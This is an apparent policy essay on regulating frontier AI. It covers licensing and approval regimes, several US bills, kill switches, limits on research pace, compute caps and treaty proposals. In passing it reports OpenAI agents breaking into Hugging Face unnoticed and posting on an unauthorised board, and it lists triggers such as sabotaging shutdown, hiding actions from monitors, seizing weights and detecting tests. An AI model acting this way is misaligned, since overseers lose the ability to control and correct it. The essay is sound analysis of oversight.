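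In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may matter as much as electricity did, but expect its effects to spread over decades because organisations change more slowly than technology. That would leave time to adapt with ordinary tools such as liability, audits and better security. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because they think these would concentrate power and leave society fragile if the policies failed.

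Their history is persuasive for harms that come from widespread use, such as lost jobs, because hospitals and banks that change slowly give regulators time. But this does not slow a developer that uses its own model the day training ends, or an attacker who does not need any organisation to change. The Hugging Face attack happened before the main model involved had any customers. Their advice to strengthen society's defences is sound on either view, and would help against a stolen or downloaded model that no regulator can recall.

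A more political objection is that talk of extinction serves AI companies. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the promise of world-changing AI as central to the companies' pitch to investors. Others add that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as discrimination and invasions of privacy.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out this "Distraction Argument" step by step and find that several steps lack support. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, while people were debating extinction, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Technology executives signed a well-known statement about the risk of extinction, but so did many academics and others who had no company to promote. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks,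 so the paper is not neutral, although readers can check its reasoning.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 on three survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophes, but it did not make them less worried about bias, misinformation or other immediate harms. However, survey participants don't have to divide a limited budget among these risks, as a regulator with 50 staff does.

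The record of European regulators supports the objection only slightly. By December 2026 the Commission had fined platforms €870 million for ordinary harms and had fined nobody under its rules for frontier models. However, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, but began enforcement against frontier developers on time. Someone who cares mainly about discrimination could reasonably resent that, though unfinished technical standards and complaints from business contributed more to the delay than fear of extinction did.

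Swoboda and colleagues also examine the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", the idea that people will have many chances to step in before AI could destroy humanity. This is probably true of most scenarios, which is a good reason to doubt the highest estimates of the risk. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had several such chances on a small scale and did not take them.

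## Should a frontier model need a government's permission?

Western officials can stop some dangerous models, but no law requires them to. Approval regulation would change this by barring a model's release until an official had reviewed the evidence and approved it.

### How medicines and aircraft win approval

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people first sends laboratory and animal results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It may start testing after 30 days unless the agency objects. It usually runs three phases of trials, each with more patients than the last, and then applies to sell the drug. The law requires "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works, and the FDA also judges whether the benefits outweigh the side effects. A standard review takes about ten months. The FDA can later withdraw approval, and the health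 secretary can suspend it immediately if the drug is an imminent hazard.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's design, the factory's production system and each finished aircraft. It requires engineers to show that the worst failures would happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If an approved design turns out to be dangerous, the agency can ground it, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

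Both systems have an application, evidence that the company pays for, a standard of proof, a decision by a public authority and a power to suspend. What happens if the authority does not respond also matters. Under a 1938 law, an American company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere, and in 1962 Congress made companies wait for the FDA to approve a new drug before selling it.

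The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November 2026, would make developers submit their models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more, MeriTalk reports. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations, but they could release the model anyway if the government missed the deadline. This would bring back the old default, and an overworked NSA would let through models it had not finished reviewing.

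### The first proposals for AI

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early and influential case for licensing AI. They argued that frontier models need special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly. Because nobody can reliably predict which model will be dangerous, they wanted regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could be.

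Their fairly cautious proposal called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and some way of making companies comply. One option for enforcing compliance was to license the deployment of frontier models and "potentially" their development. A risk assessment would determine whether a company could deploy a model, and with what restrictions, if any. They also warned that a badly designed system could stifle innovation or fall behind the technology.

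In 2024, Bengio and colleagues went further. They proposed that governments license the development of exceptionally capable systems and have the power to halt it if worrying abilities appeared.

OpenAI also openly supported licensing in 2023, according to CSIS, but US policymakers then turned against regulation. A few bills still included the idea. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes one that would have kept advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy.

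### Does the FDA's model suit AI?

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, examined this with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends on a minimum amount of experimentation. It works well for drugs because of several conditions that frontier AI meets badly:

- **The regulator can say what the product is.** A pill has a fixed formula, whereas each change to an AI model could need a new approval.
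- **Experiments can reveal the harm.** A drug trial has a list of outcomes to watch for. With AI, nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong, let alone the odds.
- **The harm stays with the users.** A bad drug mostly injures the people who take it, so a trial on 300 volunteers puts 300 people at risk. An escaped agent or an engineered virus could harm people who never used the model.
- **One company controls the product.** Other businesses adapt AI models and build them into their own services, so the licence holder may not control the version that does the damage.

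Carpenter and Ezell conclude that a simple copy of the FDA would not work, but that regulators could start with lighter rules, learn from them and improve their tests. This is good advice if there is time to follow it. However, the third condition is also a reason to want approval. If harm can spread to everyone, withdrawing the product after the first injuries may be too late, so permission in advance matters more than it does for a drug.

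### Permission to train, to use or to release

A law could require a permit at any of three steps.

**Before training**, there is no model to test, so a regulator can judge only the developer's security, its forecast of the model's abilities, and its plan for stopping if the forecast is wrong. That evidence is thin, although the FDA also has to rely on indirect evidence when a company wants to start human trials. A permit at this step is the only one that can prevent the model from being stolen or escaping during training.

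**Before internal use**, the regulator can examine a finished model that does not yet have access to the developer's code and research. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

**Before release**, the evidence is best because the developer has had months to study the model. For open-weight models, this is also the last point at which refusing permission can be effective. But a release permit does not cover a model that the company keeps for its own use.

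A release permit would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own tests. A permit for internal use would have covered it only if the law counted testing as use. But requiring a permit for testing would be awkward, because the regulator needs test results to decide whether to grant one. It might be better to regulate tests separately, as governments regulate laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Those laboratories must have suitable containment before work begins, whatever its purpose.

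Legislators can easily get this wrong. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, but the bill probably would not have covered the attack that inspired it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

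### Government testers or private ones

Officials could test models themselves or license private bodies to do it. American bills call these bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). The idea is related to the "regulatory markets" that Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. Under their proposal, the government would set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators, and require each AI company to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving those outcomes.

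Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, made a similar case for the FRONTIER Act when two members of Congress introduced it in July 2026. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he said that writing perfect rules and then leaving them unchanged won't work, because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. He wants a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

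Competition helps when buyers want the best product, but a developer forced to buy verification may want the easiest verifier. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage bonds and could take their business elsewhere. Holding verifiers accountable for outcomes might solve this for scams or data leaks, because a bad verifier's clients would soon have more of them. It does not work for rare disasters, because even a careless verifier could have a perfect record for decades. A regulator could instead give verifiers models in which it has hidden faults, and take away the licences of those that miss too many.

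Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the NSA review bill, thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. The lack of clearances matters most for weapons, since a tester without one can't compare a model's answers with classified information. There are also very few companies to test. Government testing therefore seems better for the most dangerous abilities, with private auditors doing the larger, more routine job of checking whether companies follow their own procedures.

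### Detailed rules or broad principles

Whoever does the testing needs a standard to apply. A broad principle might require a model to be safe and secure, while a detailed rule might prescribe the test for hacking ability and the score at which a model fails. Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues compared the two approaches in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). Rules are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles and make it clearer to everyone what companies must do, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking.

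They recommend starting with principles, closely supervising how each developer applies them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. The law would become more detailed as people learned which precautions work. Their reasoning depends on developers currently being best placed to invent new precautions, which is probably true.

But a licensing system makes this trade-off harder. A broad principle gives the official who grants permits a lot of discretion, and a company refused under the words "safe and secure" will suspect that politics played a part. The regulator could reduce this problem by publishing its reasons for each decision, so that past decisions gradually become a guide to future ones.

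### Three American bills

By early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious proposals for frontier AI (two are dated from press releases carried by Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | Draft SAFE AI Act |
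|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Stage | Announced 3 December | Summary published 19 November | Discussion draft released 2 December |
| Regulator | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
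| What the government can block | Release of any advanced model it has not approved | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Release of unacceptably dangerous models, with emergency orders to halt |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Of the three, only the MONITOR Act is approval regulation in the full sense, because a covered model could not be released without permission. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's present reviews.

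The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. In the July version, a new under secretary of commerce would license the verification organisations and receive companies' incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That version would also have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan's revision drops that ban, but that she had not published the full text by 26 November.

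Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and evaluators would test them before both internal and external deployment. The draft would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The sponsors' November announcement had not mentioned this liability.

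That ranking seems right, even though the MONITOR Act has the better default, which is to treat an unanswered application as denied. A permit is only as reliable as the evidence it is based on, and an evaluator who works inside the company can see a model months before anyone applies to release it. Ideally, a law would combine the SAFE Act's evaluators with the MONITOR Act's default.

The SAFE Act's worst feature is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. The first message appeared on the OpenAI agents' unauthorised board less than seven months before the SAFE draft was released. During the 18-month wait, the emergency power would help only if someone noticed the emergency without the reporting and testing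 that the rest of the Act would provide. The FRONTIER Act's July version was quicker on paper, giving the under secretary 180 days for three main sets of rules.

None of the three is close to becoming law. Only the SAFE Act has sponsors from both parties. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the first FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revision. Democrats will control Congress from January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. In September he said existing powers were adequate.

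### What the companies propose

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for regulating frontier AI. It would add a check before release, with a central role for the government's civilian testing centre (CAISI). Private assessors would examine the models, and developers would remain liable for severe harms, with no blanket immunity for following the rules.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a weakness in each of these parts of the plan. The check would have force only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If the centre is understaffed, the check will be weak, and a company would risk little by endorsing it. The plan assumes that an industry of private assessors will emerge, though there are only about five frontier companies and government testers might be faster and more independent. It also states the liability principle but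 doesn't turn it into a usable standard, and without liability, breaching the other duties would have no consequences.

Anthropic's position changed quickly. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder than before to stop a dangerous release. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed far stricter rules in a blog post. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he called for compulsory risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, evaluators with "employee-like access", and a government power to block unsafe models. A blog post commits Anthropic to much less than a bill would,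 so its lobbying in 2027 will be better evidence of what it wants.

### Would companies capture the regulator?

Critics of licensing often suspect that large companies like it because it keeps out small ones. A permit that costs $20 million would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could keep a start-up out of the market. Several of the people listed on the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though according to the paper, being listed did not mean endorsing every claim.

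The suspicion is reasonable, but capture can also produce a law that is too weak, as Anthropic's October draft suggests. Leaving companies unregulated does not remove their influence. Legislators can limit the harm to competition by regulating only the few developers at the frontier. Keeping stronger state laws in force would also make capture harder, because a company would have to win over the California and New York governments as well as the federal government.

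A regulator can also lose its independence by relying on the company's expertise. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and the agency's officials did not fully understand new flight control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. Evaluators who work inside an AI company would know more than outsiders, but they might come to see its problems as its staff do, or hope for a job there. Congress could require them to rotate between companies and ban them from working for a developer for a few years afterwards.

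### Would licensing give the government too much power?

An official who can refuse permits has power over which companies succeed in a very valuable industry. A president could use that power to punish a company that refused military work or reward one that supported the president's campaign. The government would also see each model's hacking abilities before the public did. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would do the testing, and its work includes breaking into computers.

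Court review is the usual protection. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing whether companies should be able to challenge a blocked release in federal court, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). When the risk is catastrophic, the model should stay unreleased while the court decides, because a company allowed to release the weights in the meantime could make the case pointless. Published standards, written reasons and a civilian regulator would also help.

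These protections would be weaker if the government licensed companies instead of models. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's approval to operate, and to renew it every ten years. A company's high-risk systems would need separate permission before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Supervising the whole company has advantages, but a vote in Congress is a poor way to judge whether a laboratory is secure, and it would pressure executives to agree with politicians.

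### Are there enough experts, and how long would they take?

A testing centre with a budget of $10 million a year could not run any of these systems, but charging AI companies fees would easily fix the shortage of money. Drug companies pay fees that cover much of the cost of FDA reviews, and very large platforms pay for their own supervision under the DSA. If five AI companies each paid $100 million a year, the regulator would have 50 times the centre's budget, and a company with $50 billion in revenue would pay 0.2% of it.

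The regulator would find it harder to hire qualified people than to get funding, because the companies it regulates want to hire them too. But it would have to understand only a handful of developers, whereas the FDA deals with thousands of products. Congress would probably have to let it pay well above normal government salaries.

Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice said that the audit and data-sharing provisions in the draft that became the FRONTIER Act could put companies' trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FDA and FAA have handled trade secrets for decades, but a government copy of a frontier model's weights would be an unusually attractive target for spies. Testing the model inside the company avoids the need for that copy.

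Delaying a model's release has a cost, because a model that can find software flaws can also help hospitals and banks fix them. Suppose a new model would bring the public $1 billion of benefits a month, and a review would delay its release by two months. The delay would cost the public $2 billion, which is worth paying if the review lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by more than 0.02 percentage points. A regulator could reduce the cost by letting trusted defenders use the model during the review.

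A compulsory delay at least keeps a careful company from losing customers to a careless one. That protection is weaker against foreign open-weight models, which Americans could download without permission.

### What would an approval prove?

Government approval could make people trust a model more than they should. Suppose that one in 50 new frontier models is dangerous, and that the regulator's tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly reject 10% of the safe ones. The chance that an approved model is dangerous would then be about 0.45%, down from 2%. But if customers assumed that an approved model was safe, and gave it control of so many more systems that a failure would do five times as much damage, the expected harm from an approved model would be greater than from an untested one.

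The regulator can limit this by attaching conditions to its approval, such as which customers may use the model and for what. It can also require monitoring and make the approval expire after a few months. Courts should be able to hold a developer liable even if its model had a permit. Under American law, patients can usually sue over an approved brand-name drug but often cannot sue over an approved high-risk medical device, so an AI law should say whether people can sue over an approved model.

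Tests may be too weak to show that a model is safe. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, a regulator can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a model causes a disaster in fewer than one in a million tasks would therefore take about three million realistic tests with no failures. Even that would not be enough if the model can tell when it is being tested.

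Aviation has the same difficulty with numbers. Proving through test flights that a failure happens only once in a billion flight hours would take 100 aircraft more than 3,400 years. Engineers instead work out how each part can fail and add independent backups, so that a disaster requires several unlikely failures at once. Nobody can yet do this for an AI model. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

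Tests are better at showing that a model is too weak to do a particular kind of harm. If experts spend weeks helping a model design a pathogen and it still fails, a novice is unlikely to do better with it. The British institute's tests showed that this argument no longer works for hacking with the best models. To permit such a model, regulators would have to rely on the developer's safeguards. They can try to break those safeguards themselves before deciding, which would at least catch the ones that fail easily.

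The standard of proof would mostly determine how many models a regulator refused. If developers had to show only that they had taken reasonable precautions, most models would probably pass. If they had to show that a catastrophe was as unlikely as a fatal design failure in an airliner, no frontier developer could do so today. The licensing law would then amount to a ban until the science improved.

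## Could governments slow or stop the development of more powerful AI?

Requiring a licence that no developer can earn would stop AI development, even if governments didn't intend it to. Governments could also slow or stop development deliberately, and in September 2026 even leaders of AI companies asked them to. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower growth in AI capabilities, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump replied by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He also called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

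The proposals range from a duty to build an off switch to a worldwide halt that could last decades.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Who checks | What sets it off | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Use of a dangerous model | Department of Homeland Security | A loss-of-control incident, or unintended AI conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million of damage | The company keeps the weights, so it can restore the model |
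| Draft SAFE AI Act | Growth in capabilities, and automated AI research | Government evaluators inside companies | A decision by the federal testing centre | At the centre's discretion |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Models above 10^25 operations, and superintelligence | A new federal department | Passage of the law | The pause ends once the department is running; the ban is permanent |
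| International halt | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | A coalition led by the US and China | Entry into force | When safety research has a long record of success |

### An off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act would not slow development. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, a developer would have to be able to refuse new requests, block suspicious accounts, cut a model's computing power, disable a single ability, or shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The company would carry out the order, and officials could check compliance afterwards through audits, operating data and site inspections.

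The bill's triggers are better than those in most AI laws. They include a model that sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitoring systems, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. None of these requires an injury, so officials could respond to near misses that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of R Street doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough. He also fears that companies would meet the official minimum and stop competing on safety. His doubt about speed seems right, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over about three days and OpenAI noticed only afterwards. An order that requires consultation with two other senior officials would probably have come too late.

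But a company that has built an off switch can use it without waiting for an order. Officials could also require developers to move services that depend on a model to a backup or an earlier version. This is one of the bill's best details, because people will be reluctant to switch off a model that hospitals rely on.

### Speed limits on research

The draft SAFE AI Act would regulate AI development itself. The federal testing centre could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on its research inputs. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators inside the companies would be well placed to check compliance, since they could see how many AI agents were working and on what. But the centre would have to define "meaningful"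 carefully, because a person who approves a thousand AI-written changes a day provides very little oversight.

Fully automated research could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one and progress keeps accelerating. According to Common Dreams, Amodei has suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four such generations a year. Leading companies already release new models only every few months, so the rule might not slow them much today, but it would prevent a feedback loop that produced a new generation every week. It would not limit how much each generation improves on the last. To do that, a regulator would need to limit capabilities, which are much harder to measure than a waiting period.

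People in the industry call this "pacing the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as controlling when AIs above a chosen level of capability appear, in one country or worldwide. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

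Some companies have started to slow down a little voluntarily. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model from November to January while it improved security, although smaller research projects continued. OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Anyone can check whether Anthropic's short delay happened, but it is hard to see how anyone would check OpenAI's limits, since there is no agreed scale for how much smarter than a person a machine is.

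### What inspectors could count

Computing power is easier to police than a model's intelligence, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that very few factories can make. A single country could enforce a cap on computing power through the owners of large data centres and the cloud companies that rent out chips, since they know who is using how many chips and for how long. These companies would have to pool their records, because a developer could split its training among several of them.

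A worldwide cap would take much more work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. The plan would forbid new training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. People could still use existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, or the equivalent outside a monitored facility. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

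Rough arithmetic shows why the limit is so low. An H100 can do about 10^15 useful operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, while 10,000 would need little more than a day. Ten thousand chips would also draw about 14 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company, whereas 16 would draw about 20 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an office building.

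Inspectors would first have to find the chips that companies and governments already own. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police do this by combining sales records, compulsory reports, power use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Registering only new chips would be easier, but the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, even if they are a small share of the world's supply. Voluntary registration would not satisfy anyone, since the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

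Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are doing, because running an existing model would stay legal while training a new one might not. Reinforcement learning makes the two hard to tell apart, since much of it consists of running a model to produce answers and then scoring them. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the monitoring, but engineers still have to develop them.

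### Why better algorithms weaken a cap

Like the compute thresholds in existing laws, a cap becomes weaker every year as training methods improve, even if nobody cheats. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years. Anyone could then train it without approval in about a week, using the 16 chips they are allowed to keep. If methods improved sixfold a year, the same drop would take about two and a half years.

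If governments kept lowering the 16-chip limit, cutting it to a third every year, it would fall to a single chip in two and a half years, and after that they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

They would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable, while leaving room for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers, and check that approved training runs use only approved methods. A single discovery can greatly reduce the computing power AI needs. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it sevenfold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

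AI may already have undermined this part of the plan, because inspectors can interview 10,000 researchers but not the agents that now do a growing share of the research at OpenAI. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that once models could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be much more intrusive. METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic suggests that companies are close to that point and may have already passed it.

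A research ban would also face a constitutional problem in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. Classifying AI research would be a prior restraint, a government ban on publication in advance, which courts rarely allow. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the government used that law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after others published similar material, and a better training method could spread in the same way.

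### Does the nuclear model fit?

Many proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, draws on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and receive help with civil nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that these countries do not divert uranium or plutonium into bombs.

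An agency could keep accounts of AI chips much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does of enriched uranium, because both are expensive and come from a few large, conspicuous factories. But a limit on chips would be harder to maintain. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, and it does not have to lower that figure every year. A limit on chips would have to be lowered as research made it possible to build equally powerful AI with fewer of them.

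AI is also much easier to copy and repurpose than nuclear technology. A thief who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as there are computers to run them, whereas a stolen bomb can't be copied. Fuel for an ordinary power station needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, which gives inspectors time to notice, but a data centre could switch from serving customers to forbidden training overnight.

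The nuclear treaty has also survived cheating. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. These failures made the world more dangerous but did not destroy it. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a single successful violation of an AI treaty could. An AI treaty would therefore need better inspections than the nuclear one, even though AI development is harder to inspect.

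The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger provision on paper, which lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice. No member used it in the convention's first 25 years, presumably because accusing another government is politically risky. An AI agency would do better to inspect every member routinely.

### Stopping when a warning line is crossed

A treaty could also let development continue until AI crossed an agreed warning line, and then stop it. Amodei has proposed a similar deal with China, described in LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. The deal would ban some uses, such as designing biological weapons, require tests before release, and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. The two countries could also pause development together if the risks became too high.

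A treaty to halt AI development only if the risks become too high should be easier to sign than one requiring an immediate halt, because governments that think the danger is exaggerated can expect never to have to stop. But if two governments have to agree at the time that the risks are too high, the one that is ahead will have a reason to disagree. They could avoid this by agreeing on a threshold in advance, for example a model that can escape a standard test environment or do a month of AI research without help.

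Scher and colleagues object to waiting until such a line is crossed, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. By the time a test detects one, the model exists and someone may have stolen it. The treaty would then have to control who runs the model, which is harder than preventing its training. A conditional treaty therefore needs a line well below the point of real danger, and governments would have to be willing to stop development over what may look like a false alarm.

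### A ban in American law

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and "AI building AI", without waiting for a warning. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most tasks, or that could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Executives who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could have to surrender their technology to be destroyed.

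It is difficult to know whether a model meets this definition before it is built, so prevention would depend largely on a temporary pause. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The department could meet both conditions before anyone had learned how to make a more powerful model safe. After the pause, advanced models would need federal approval, and their safety would depend on how strictly the department applied its rules.

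Scher and colleagues suggest stricter conditions for ending the halt they propose: a field of safety research with years of success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Meeting these conditions could take decades, and governments might disagree about whether they had been met.

The American bill would also forbid models that deceive people or try to escape human oversight. Given the incidents of July 2026, that ban could cover models already on sale. Casar, the bill's sponsor in the House, has promised that nobody will lose ChatGPT, so the drafters presumably intend a narrower ban.

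### The case against slowing down

Opponents most often object that if the United States stops, China will take the lead. Scher and colleagues largely agree when it comes to a full stop by one country. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

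An American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, because they learn a great deal from American ones. They train on the answers of American models, copy proven methods and buy older training data cheaply. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If American companies held their models back for six months of tests, their Chinese competitors would also have to wait six months to learn from those models.

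Restrictions on computing power would shrink the United States' lead over China, but possibly by less than one might expect. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months, and American companies would lose about that much of their lead if they gave up half their computing power. This is a very rough calculation, and the loss would keep growing if China went on adding chips while the United States did not.

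**Lost benefits.** Amodei thinks a full pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he cites AI's potential in medicine and science and the danger of letting authoritarian states build it first. He also believes developers can make it safe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that Amodei does not explain why he believes this, and that the worry about authoritarian states seems to concern a pause without China. Zvi wants to know whether Amodei would support a pause that included everybody. His answer would show how much of his opposition is about China and how much is about the lost benefits.

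Scher and colleagues would preserve the benefits of existing models and allow new specialised ones, but their cap is very strict. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could download in early 2025, took about four times as much computing power to train as they would allow. A hospital could keep using today's general models for decades, but nobody could train a better one at that scale, so patients it might have saved would die. The halt would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe enough to justify those deaths.

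Governments that track chips and interview researchers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because as few as one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. This is a good reply if superintelligence is near, but otherwise citizens would be giving up privacy for little benefit. Their proposed agreement would also put the United States and China in charge of its executive council, which other countries may resent, as many resent the five official nuclear powers.

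**Evasion.** A government that signs the agreement might still run a secret project. Coalition members could pressure a small country with sanctions, or go further and disrupt its data centres, but neither would be a safe way to stop a nuclear-armed country from cheating. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

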